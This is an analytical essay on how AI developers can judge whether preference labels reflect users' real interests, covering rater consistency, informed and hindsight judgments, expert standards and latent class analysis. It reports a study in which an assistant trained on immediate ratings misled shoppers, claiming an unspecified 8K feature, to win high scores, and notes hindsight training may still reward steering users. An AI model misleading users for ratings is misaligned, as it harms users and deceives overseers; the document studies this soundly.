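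Flattery could easily bias users' choices without making them unstable. A developer might swap the order of two answers, reword the question and ask again a week later, but if the same answer is flattering throughout, users who like flattery may prefer it every time. The developer would have to vary the flattery to detect its influence.

### When most people reject what most people prefer

Frame monotonicity can also fail, because some people do the opposite of what a default encourages. Goldin and Reck prove that in this case, most people may prefer an option that a majority rejects in every observed frame. Here is an invented case with 100 customers:

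| Customers | Opt-in | Opt-out | Actual preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who always refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40 who follow the default | Refuse | Share | Share |
| 30 who go against the default | Share | Refuse | Share |

Of 100 customers, 70 refuse to share under opt-in and 60 refuse under opt-out, yet 70 prefer to share. The consistency principle holds, because the customers who refuse under both defaults do prefer to refuse. But they are a minority, and the customers who switch in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would therefore conclude that only 30 to 40 percent of customers prefer to share.

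If a and b are the proportions who choose an option in the two frames, then without monotonicity, the proportion who prefer it can be anywhere between

max(a + b − 1, 0) and min(a + b, 1)

For the original privacy figures, this gives a range of 5 to 100 percent, which tells the company almost nothing.

People who always defy a default are probably rare, and enrollment in the pension data rose under opt-out in every group of employees that Goldin and Reck examined. Monotonicity is less plausible for some features of AI answers, such as a warm tone, which may win over some users and irritate others. So even if most users choose the same answer in both a warm and a neutral version of a comparison, the developer can't conclude that most users prefer it.

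### Raters who contradict themselves

AI developers can check stability more directly by asking the same rater twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items later, rewording them, swapping the order of the answers, and comparing a rater's scores across items that involve the same value. They use the results to sort responses into four types that call for different treatment.

One of their datasets, PRISM, contains people's ratings of AI replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They classified the cases as follows:

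| Type of response | Cases | Example of one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion to report | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the task or wasn't paying attention | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
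| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

A developer would probably lose nothing by discarding the scores for "Hello". But the researchers didn't assign these categories from the scores alone. They also asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and they accept that others might classify some cases differently. So even deciding that an unstable answer is empty requires a view about what people might care about.

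In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In about one case in six, a rater's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

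The researchers also examined four pairs in which they judged one prompt to be more harmful, but it is less certain that raters who disagreed with them were inconsistent. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it records. The researchers expected raters to find the second more harmful because it covers more information. Someone who worries more about sharing than about recording could sensibly disagree, but a rater who scored the first more than 15 points higher counted as strongly inconsistent.

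### What the filter removes

To study the effect of inconsistency on the overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater a score for each topic, such as privacy or child harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the topic / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same topic similarly. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

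The finding that filtering flips 18.6 percent of majority verdicts also needs some care, because the figure may combine two separate counts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts, which brings the combined total to nearly 19 percent.

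A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether raters contradict themselves. It measures how much their scores vary across different prompts on the same topic, and those prompts really do differ. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and deliberately chose many borderline ones. Consider two invented raters who each score five prompts on two topics, arranged from mild to severe:

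| Rater | Privacy prompts | Crime prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 |
| Second | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | About 1.1 |

The first rater reacts to the topic and ignores the request, while the second distinguishes mild requests from severe ones. A filter based on this ratio would keep the first rater and remove the second.

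This could also help explain why the more consistent raters gave higher scores. Someone who considers a whole topic dangerous will give all its prompts high scores, while someone who judges each request separately will give some of them low scores. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the less consistent raters as unstable and overly permissive. Some of them probably were careless, but we can't tell which from the ratio. The researchers found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't target a particular group, though it may still remove people who draw finer distinctions or have more mixed views.

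Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to individual raters, which suggests that some of the raters' disagreement is meaningful. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three common ways to filter out spammers on two datasets with known spammers. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with others. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of raters. Beyond that, the average label moved away from the honest raters' average. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that developers can raise their agreement scores by dropping dissenting raters, without improving the data.

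Most of the spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data looked much like honest raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who clicks "No" every time would pass any test that repeats or rewords the questions. The filters in that study were mostly based on disagreement between raters, so the 5 percent figure doesn't apply directly to a test of whether raters agree with themselves. But it is a reason for caution about removing half of the raters.

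Even if 18.6 percent is the right figure, it only shows that the choice of raters matters. To show that the filtered verdicts are better, a developer would need independent evidence of harm, at least for the prompts whose verdicts changed. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when half the raters are removed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for validity.

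In a large dataset, individual answers may not need to be stable for their average to be unbiased. Suppose the right score for a prompt is 50. A rater who says 70 every time is consistent, but collecting more of that rater's scores would never correct the error. Another rater who says 30, 50 and 70 on three occasions is inconsistent, but has the correct average of 50.

### What stability is evidence for

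Instability is a useful warning. If a change that shouldn't matter alters someone's answer, at least one of the two answers doesn't reflect a settled preference. The developer can then look for the cause or collect more evidence before training on either answer.

Stability is evidence only that the features the developer varied didn't determine the answer. Swapping the order of the answers wouldn't expose the loan user's mistake. Stating the cost as $2,680 would, but a developer probably wouldn't try that unless they already suspected that users misread interest rates.

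A label that passes such tests can therefore be certified conditionally. The label is right if the user has a preference that reflects their interests and no single bias affected the answers in every frame tested. This is easier to believe when the frames are more varied. But a developer who keeps only the stable labels will have a larger share from people with strong or simple preferences, and may train an assistant that serves everyone else badly.

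Such a dataset would probably exclude the bakery user, who favored A before the shop failed and B afterwards. Another user might lose just as much of their savings and still say that leaving the job was right. That answer is better evidence for A than a single excited judgment, although someone who can't bear to admit a mistake would also give it.

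## Better information, hindsight and expertise as tests of a label

Stability tests compare judgments that someone makes from much the same position. A developer can also look for a judge in a better position, such as the same user with more information or hindsight, or an expert. The developer then needs a reason to think that this judge's view is closer to the user's interests.

### What a fully informed person would want

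Many philosophers think things are good for people because people want them. The simplest form of this view can't be right, because people often want things only because they are misinformed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things they would enjoy. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

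Full-information accounts handle these cases by defining what is good for someone as what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like to live with. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who relied on the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options being compared. Richard Brandt's 1979 version counts the desires that would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the facts.

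A fully informed version of the loan user would not need a leaflet on compound interest, but the actual user would benefit from one. In the 1980s, Peter Railton therefore refined the idea by asking what the informed version, acting as a kind of ideal adviser, would want for the actual person. Fumagalli notes that even leading critics of these accounts regard this change as a step in the right direction.

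If a full-information account is true, a fully informed label is correct by definition, because the informed preference is what makes one option better than the other. In practice, developers can supply only a few facts, so they would have to show that those facts move the user toward the preference the user would have with all the facts. This is plausible for the loan, since the interest rate is the main thing the user got wrong.

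### Information that only experience can provide

In the bakery example, the user would need to know what it is like both to run a shop and to stay in the job. In the 1980s and 1990s, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all argued that nobody could know this about every life open to them.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare possible first kisses by experience, a person would have to go through more than one. But once they have kissed someone, no later kiss can be what it would have been for a person who had never kissed anyone. Lives can exclude one another in the same way. Someone who has run a bakery for ten years can no longer find out what it is like to spend those years in an office, never having run a bakery.

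A defender can imagine an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. But the adviser must react to those memories with some particular temperament. A cautious adviser will recall the bakery's bad months with dread, while an adventurous one may recall them fondly. Rosati argued that the actual person might not recognize a fully informed person's judgments as authoritative. Loeb thought the adviser would differ so much from the person that it is hard to see why the adviser's motives should matter to the person's good.

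Velleman's objection concerns how the adviser learns the facts. The same fact can come as a sentence, a chart or a film, and each may affect a person differently. The borrower who decided against a loan after seeing its cost in large red type had learned no new fact. Requiring the adviser to know every fact doesn't settle which presentation to use.

It is also unclear which facts full information should include. Fumagalli cites Alexander Sarch's objection that the account becomes uninformative if they include the true theory of well-being. An adviser who knew that theory would give good advice, but we couldn't use the adviser to find out what the theory is.

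These objections weaken the claim that every choice has a single, fully informed verdict much more than they weaken the ordinary practice of finding out more before deciding. The user could work in a bakery for a month and learn a good deal about the hours and the customers. But the month might also make the user fond of the place, and the new preference would then reflect both the information and the attachment.

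### Why idealize?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks our good depends on our desires should look to idealized desires. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares idealizing desires to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch.

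If informed desires are better because they track an independent fact about what is good for us, then our desires don't make things good. We also need some account of that fact to know which conditions make our desires track it better. If informed desires instead determine what is good for us, we need some other justification for choosing the conditions under which a desire counts as informed.

Enoch considers several reasons for appealing to idealized desires instead of actual ones. One is that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts. But many theories could be made to fit the verdicts we already accept, so Enoch wants a further reason to believe this one. A second reason is that people already try to learn more before making important decisions. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that they believe there is an independent fact to discover. Enoch allows that the problem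 is less serious for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as several of the leading defenders of idealization do.

Sobel replies that the information is meant to give people an accurate picture of their options. For example, to find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best, we might cleanse their palate between tastes, vary the order, and make sure they are equally hungry each time. We can design this test without knowing which flavor should win, and even run it blind. The test does aim at an independent fact, but that fact is what each flavor tastes like to this person, not which flavor is good for them.

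Sobel adds that someone who wants an option because of a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want the option as it really is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage that isn't available. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the verdicts they wanted, since what a fully informed person would want is notoriously hard to work out. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

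Sobel's reply gives a good reason to correct the loan label. The user wanted a loan that would cost $200, and no such loan existed. A developer can therefore prefer the informed judgment without taking a view on how the user should spend money.

However, the reply doesn't justify every condition in the ice cream test. It is fair to make the taster equally hungry for each flavor, but that leaves open how hungry they should be. They may like the richest flavor best after a long walk and prefer a sorbet after a large dinner, even though they taste each flavor accurately both times. Likewise, the bakery user may picture both lives accurately on an exciting day and on a gloomy one, and still weigh them differently.

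A developer who trusts only calm judgments could argue that calm people see more clearly what is good for them. This argument requires an independent account of what is good for people. The developer could instead say that a person's good is simply what they want when calm, but would then have to explain why what they want when excited doesn't count.

People don't agree on whether excitement or calm is the right mood for deciding how to live, so convention can't settle the question as it does for color. People can define an object's color by how it looks in daylight, even if no deeper fact makes daylight the right light, because nearly everyone accepts that convention and little depends on the choice.

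### How simulated hindsight works

Hindsight gives the user information that nobody could have supplied in advance. Liang and colleagues used it to train AI assistants, with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They worried that someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how things will turn out, and that the assistant can influence the guess. An assistant that promises too much then gets a high rating before the user discovers the problem.

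Liang and colleagues' main task was online shopping. The assistant saw the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions, and helped a customer who couldn't see the features. The customer had one must-have feature, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing. Similar tasks involved choosing restaurants and online courses.

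Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 preferences for training and 1,000 for validation. In the ordinary version, it gave its preference before receiving any information about the purchase. In the "partial hindsight" version, it first received information on whether the product met the requirement. In the "oracle" version, it received all the relevant information, including facts about the products it hadn't bought.

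The researchers scored each purchase with a formula they called true utility:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid

For example, if two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

They trained the assistant with two standard methods. PPO uses a reward model, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains on the preferences directly. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B as the assistant, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

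| Training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers were very satisfied but mostly bought the wrong product. In one conversation, this assistant recommended a $1,010 television for its 8K resolution, although the product details didn't specify a resolution. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended the cheapest television that had 8K resolution.

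The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate for the method to help. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes during PPO training, true utility still reached 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't see the assistant's sales pitch, so the assistant gains nothing by making the pitch more optimistic. A poor simulator adds errors, but flattering the customer doesn't change them.

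### What the human study measured

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. They used two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. Half the participants used the one trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

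| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they did not show that one assistant was misleading its customers. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

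Those three rows aren't independent findings, though. Buyers learned the same fact before they gave the second rating and decided whether to return the product. Someone who learns that their television lacks the one feature they needed will lower the rating and return the television for the same reason. The regret rate therefore can't confirm that the second rating is a better guide to people's interests than the first.

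The researchers calculated true utility from the purchase and the product details, so it is independent of both ratings. By this measure, the assistant trained on hindsight led people to buy more suitable products at better prices. This is comparative certification, and it was possible because the researchers had assigned the participants their interests. The formula is a small theory of what is good for a shopper, with the required feature first and price second.

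Even so, true utility isn't fully independent of the training. The simulated customer learned whether the product met the requirement, which also determines whether a purchase scores above or below zero, so training an assistant on that fact was likely to improve the score. Tests of factual accuracy are a more independent check. On one set of tests for made-up information, the assistant trained only on shopping with hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. This is good evidence that the assistant became more honest, but an honest answer about an email address or a news story doesn't show what serves a user.

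Partial hindsight can miss a bad purchase. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The formula scores this purchase at 770/950, or about 0.81. But a customer who learns only that the racks are adjustable will be perfectly happy, because they don't know they could have saved $180. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but outside a simulation people rarely find out much about the options they turned down.

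### Whether simulated people react as real people would

Liang and colleagues also compared the simulated customer with real people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each said which of two stores had served them better, and the model agreed with the majority every time. It also made the same purchasing decisions in 95 percent of cases. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios are few: a model that agreed with the majority only 80 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in nine. The scenarios also involved clear requirements, on which people are likely to agree.

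People vary more in how they react to a failed business. Liang and colleagues recommend tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's goals and attitude to risk. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) develops a related technique in which one language model writes a description of a user from a real conversation, and others use the description to imitate the user. Judges compare the imitation with what the user did, and the first model revises the description to correct the differences. This could make simulated users more realistic, but it tests whether the imitation behaves like the user, and the user's behavior may be mistaken.

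Another study suggests that simulated people may change their minds too readily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with particular misconceptions. When given feedback, they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh. Weaker models reacted to detailed feedback even when it addressed a different misconception from their assigned one. Models that were better at solving problems were, if anything, worse at staying in character.

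A model simulating the bakery user may infer from a prompt saying the shop has closed that staying in the job would have been safer, and mark answer B regardless of how the real user would have felt. A developer would then mistake the model's reasoning about risk for the user's hindsight.

### Luck, adaptation and the bakery

Whether the television had 8K resolution was already settled when the customer bought it, but whether the bakery would thrive was still uncertain when the user had to decide. Suppose ten users with the same savings and the same hopes all open bakeries, and four of the shops close. If each user judges in hindsight by the result, six will choose A and four will choose B, although all ten made the same decision on the same information.

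Pooling the labels removes some of the luck, but a simple count can still give the wrong answer. Suppose that opening a shop leaves a user $30,000 better off than staying if it survives and $60,000 worse off if it closes, and that only money matters. The average result is

0.6 × $30,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$6,000

Most of the hindsight labels favor A, yet the users lose money on average. To detect this, a developer would have to record how much better or worse each outcome was. Alternatively, the developer could show users all ten outcomes before they decide, rather than one afterwards. This gives users a better forecast, but they still have to weigh a likely success against a larger, less likely failure, which was already the hard part of the decision.

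The timing of hindsight also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of the future, the difference in utility they measure between two ways of advising someone is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at each step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a year, rewards range from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9. The largest possible difference is then 10 points. A judgment made after three years could be off by up to 6.6 points, and one made after thirty years by at most 0.4. A shop that struggles for three years and then thrives will look like a mistake if the developer asks before it starts to thrive.

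The proof requires a person's underlying preferences to stay the same. That is reasonable when the user is choosing a television, but running a bakery may change what the user wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. The effect is most common when people start with weak or uncertain preferences. People also tend to persist with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it.

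So the bakery user might leave the job, grow attached to the shop and mark A, or stay, settle back into office life and mark B. Either way, the user would endorse the choice in hindsight. An assistant trained on such labels would get good ratings for either recommendation, as long as the user followed it and adapted. Simulated hindsight removes the reward for misleading users about an outcome, but it can still reward steering them toward outcomes they will get used to.

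One way to look for adaptation is to compare how people rate their lives with what they would give up to change them. Bernheim gives the example of colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Most people expect that a colostomy would make them extremely unhappy, but patients report being about as happy as anyone else. Yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. Bernheim suspects that patients rate their happiness against a new idea of what is normal, and may also be reluctant to admit to being sad.

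A developer could similarly ask a contented baker whether they would go back to their old job at the same salary. If they would, their high rating is weak evidence for A. If they wouldn't, their preferences may have adapted along with their ratings, or they may have been right to leave.

### Regret over facts and regret over values

Bernheim rejects regret as a test because it arbitrarily favors the later point of view. The later judge knows more, but may also be exhausted, embarrassed, or at a stage of life when other things matter. Bernheim mentions the popular saying that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at work. People at the end of their lives no longer have rent to pay, so they can easily wish they had worked less. They may be right, but judging later doesn't show that they are.

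Regret is more useful when the person can explain it. If the bakery closes and the user comes to favor B, the change has several possible explanations, and they justify different corrections.

| The user's explanation | What changed | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| I thought one such shop in ten closed within three years, but it was four in ten | A false belief about a fact available at the time | The original label was mistaken if the true figure would have changed the user's mind |
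| The city closed the street for six months | Nobody could have known this in advance | The result was unlucky, which doesn't make the decision a mistake |
| I had no idea how tiring it is to start work at four every morning | The user's idea of what the job is like | The original label may have been mistaken, especially if the user could easily have found out |
| Security matters more to me than it used to | The user's values | The labels reflect different values, and regret doesn't show which to use |

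In the first case, the developer relies on the fact the user mentions, and the regret only helps the developer find it. The developer can check the closure rate and ask similar users whether knowing it would change their decision. In the last case, the regret doesn't point to any fact that anyone could check.

Real explanations are often mixed. A user may say they misjudged the hours when they have lost enthusiasm, because bad information is easier to admit than a change of heart. People also tend to remember having known all along how things would turn out. It therefore helps to record the user's beliefs before the decision, with the kind of comprehension questions Bernheim recommends. If the user said at the time that four in ten such shops close, and later claims to have thought it was one in ten, that mistake can't explain the choice.

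The user has now lived with the consequences, which is a good argument for the later values when experience has taught the user something about the work, as in the third row. The argument is weaker when experience has changed what they care about, because another outcome would have changed it differently. A user whose shop had thrived might now say that security matters less to them than it used to.

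### Whether experts differ only in what they know

An expert can have the relevant knowledge before the decision, and has no past choice of their own to justify. The best-known study to use experts as a standard looks at how pharmacists shop. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) combined household purchase records with surveys of shoppers' occupations and knowledge. It covered headache remedies that stores sell both as a national brand and as a cheaper store brand with the same active ingredient.

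The average consumer chose the national brand 26 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for pharmacists. Better-informed shoppers in general were also less likely to pay extra for a brand. The pattern was similar for basics such as salt and sugar, where chefs devoted 12 percentage points less of their purchases to national brands than similar people who weren't chefs.

If pharmacists differ from other shoppers only in what they know, an average shopper with a pharmacist's knowledge would also buy the brand 9 percent of the time. Average shoppers buy the brand in 26 of every 100 purchases. Assuming that better information would never lead anyone to switch from the store's version to the brand, shoppers would still make 9 of those 26 purchases if they were better informed, and the other 17 are mistakes.

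A developer could treat each purchase as a welfare label and reverse the 26 in every 100 that favor the brand. Pharmacists buy the brand 9 percent of the time. If the average consumer would do the same with a pharmacist's knowledge, 17 of the reversals would be right and nine would be wrong, so the corrected set would have eight more correct labels than the raw one. The correction helps only if more than half of the reversals are right, which requires that the average consumer, with that knowledge, would buy the brand less than 13 percent of the time. Differences in taste could therefore put that share up to four percentage points above the pharmacists' before the correction stopped helping.

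There are some reasons to expect such a difference. In an Alabama Public Radio (2013) report on the research, several people explained why they had bought a branded painkiller. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap. One woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. A lawyer had decided it was worth a couple of dollars to avoid the effort of comparing products.

Learning that the tablets contain the same drug would remove the lawyer's reason for paying extra, because he would no longer have anything to work out, but it might not affect the woman's choice. If a pharmacist is less sentimental about aspirin after handling it every day, the study would count the woman's purchase as a mistake when it may only reflect a different taste. Some people may also get more relief from a brand they trust, and a pharmacist who knows the tablets are equivalent may not get that benefit.

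Researchers can partly check whether pharmacists' tastes differ from those of other shoppers. They can compare pharmacists with people of similar income and education, since salary or schooling might affect shopping habits. They can also check whether pharmacists avoid brands when buying goods they have no special knowledge of, as they would tend to do if they simply disliked brands. Well-informed shoppers outside the profession also buy fewer branded goods, which is harder to attribute to something peculiar about pharmacists.

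The most direct test would be to tell ordinary shoppers what pharmacists know and see what they buy. If the brand share of their purchases fell to about 9 percent, differences in taste would explain little of the gap between shoppers and pharmacists. If it fell only to 18 percent, either tastes differ or the shoppers didn't believe what they were told. But if every shopper could be informed this way, the developer could use the shoppers' own informed choices as the standard and wouldn't need the pharmacists.

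Experts are therefore most useful as a standard when the options differ in few ways that anyone could care about. Two tablets with the same drug come close to this. Ketchup recipes differ, so someone who chooses Heinz over the store's own brand isn't necessarily confused. Jesse Shapiro, who co-wrote the study, told the radio reporter that he buys Heinz because he thinks it is better.

Running a bakery and keeping an office job differ in almost every way that matters to people. Working bakers know what the job is like, but they liked it enough to stay. Former bakers know too, but may dislike it more than the user would. A loan officer knows how often bakeries fail, but the bank shares in the losses and gets none of the satisfaction. These experts could well agree on the closure rate and the working hours while giving opposite advice. A developer can pass the experts' forecasts on to the user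 with some confidence, but has much less reason to replace the user's label with an expert's.

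## What agreement among imperfect criteria can show

Judgments made with more information, in hindsight or by an expert go wrong in different ways. A well-informed user may judge in a passing mood, a user looking back may have adapted to whatever happened, and an expert may want different things from life than the user does. If all three judgments still favor the same answer, it is unlikely that three unrelated flaws produced the same mistake. Triangulation treats this agreement as evidence that the answer is right, which offers a way to get a trustworthy label from criteria that are too unreliable to use alone.

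### What three agreeing labels are worth

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be the one that serves a user better. Three criteria each pick the better answer 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another any more likely. All three are right in 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

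0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose the criteria share a bias, such as a weakness for confident answers, that misleads all three in 15 percent of cases. For each criterion still to be right 80 percent of the time overall, it must be right in 0.80/0.85, or about 94 percent, of the other cases. If the errors in those other cases are independent, all three criteria are right in 70.9 percent of all cases and wrong in 15.0 percent. Their agreement is then worth much less:

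0.709 / (0.709 + 0.150) ≈ 82.5%

One criterion alone is correct in 80 percent of cases, and adding two others that share its bias improves on that very little. Yet the three criteria with the shared bias all agree in 86 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for three independent ones. High agreement may mean that the criteria are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

Adding criteria doesn't correct a bias they all share. If ten independent criteria agree, the odds that they are right are more than a million to one. If ten criteria with a shared bias agree, they are right only about 76 percent of the time, which is worse than one criterion alone. This is because they always agree on the wrong answer in cases the bias affects, but agree only about 55 percent of the time in other cases, where each still makes occasional errors. Perfect agreement among many imperfect criteria is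 therefore a reason to suspect a shared bias.

Errors can also be related in a way that makes agreement more valuable. Suppose a cautious loan officer always recognizes when staying in a job is better, but also recommends staying in 40 percent of the cases where opening a bakery is better. An enthusiastic user makes the opposite mistake at the same rate. If each option is better half the time, each judge is right 80 percent of the time. But they are never both wrong about the same case, so they are right whenever they agree. Real biases aren't this regular, but a verdict that goes against a judge's known bias is good evidence.

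Even agreement among criteria that share a bias can justify a correction. Suppose a developer reverses a raw label only when all three criteria oppose it, and the raw labels are right 70 percent of the time, independently of the criteria. In the shared-bias example, about 67 percent of the reversals would be right, well over the 50 percent that comparative certification requires. But this calculation assumes that the accuracies and the amount of shared bias are known, and a developer knows neither.

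### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Doctors have a similar problem when no perfect test exists for a disease. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Statisticians call this approach latent class analysis because the true condition is latent, or hidden. According to Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

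A simplified version shows how it works. Assume that the criteria make independent errors and that each errs equally often in both directions. Let a be a criterion's accuracy, and let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect criterion. For any two criteria, let g be the proportion of cases in which they agree minus the proportion in which they disagree. Then g is the product of their two values of c. Three criteria give three such products, which is enough to solve for each c:

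c₁² = (g₁₂ × g₁₃) / g₂₃

Suppose informed and hindsight labels agree in 74 percent of cases, informed and expert labels in 58 percent, and hindsight and expert labels in 56 percent. The values of g are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the informed labels, c² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64, so c is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the hindsight labels and 60 percent for the expert labels, so the developer has estimated all three accuracies without knowing the right answer to any of the cases.

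The full method allows each criterion to err more often in one direction. With three criteria, there are seven unknowns: the proportion of cases in which A is better and, for each criterion, the chance of picking A when A is better and the chance of picking A when B is better. Three labels can form eight patterns, from AAA to BBB, and because their frequencies add up to 1, seven of them are free to vary. That is just enough to find the seven unknowns. Two criteria give only three free frequencies, which is too few to find their five unknowns.

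Two imperfect criteria can be enough to estimate each other's error rates if the analyst applies both to two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used results from two tuberculosis skin tests, both given in a school district and a sanatorium. They assumed that each test had the same error rates in both places but that the disease was more common in one. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of infected people. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent.

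If a developer tried to copy this result by comparing, say, questions about loans with questions about careers, the error rates might differ between the two populations, because an expert who is reliable about loans may be much less reliable about careers. The developer would also have no equivalent of the laboratory culture to check the estimates against.

### The two assumptions that remain

Latent class analysis assumes the criteria do better than chance. In the worked example, c² = 0.64 has two solutions, 0.8 and −0.8. The observed labels fit criteria that are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time, but they fit equally well if the criteria are right 10, 20 and 40 percent of the time and the better and worse answers are swapped in every case. Hui and Walter have the same two mirror-image solutions and choose between them using prior knowledge that the standard test is of some use.

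This is easy to accept for a tuberculosis test, and plausible for welfare labels in general, since people probably know what serves them more often than not. But developers worry most about particular cases, such as conversations in which the assistant flattered the user. Criteria that do well overall could do worse than chance on those conversations, and a developer who analyzed only them would then get the estimates backwards.

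The other assumption is conditional independence, which means once we know which answer is really better, one criterion's label gives no further information about another's. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) points out that with three tests, the data can't show whether this assumption holds.

Each pair of the three criteria with the shared bias agrees in about 90.6 percent of cases, so g is 0.81 and c is 0.90. The method therefore gives an accuracy of 95 percent for each criterion, although the true figure is 80 percent. If the bias favors A as often as B, every pattern of labels is exactly as common as it would be with three independent criteria that were 95 percent accurate. A developer who assumed independence would be 99.99 percent confident in a unanimous label that has an 82.5 percent chance of being right.

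Errors of this size occur in real data. Pepe and Janes applied the method to three hearing tests on 666 subjects, for whom they also had a definitive diagnosis. The model estimated that someone who tested positive on all three had a 99.2 percent chance of impaired hearing, but only 63.3 percent of these people had it. For people who tested negative on all three, the model's estimate was below 1 percent, but 23 percent had impaired hearing. The model also overestimated the accuracy of every test.

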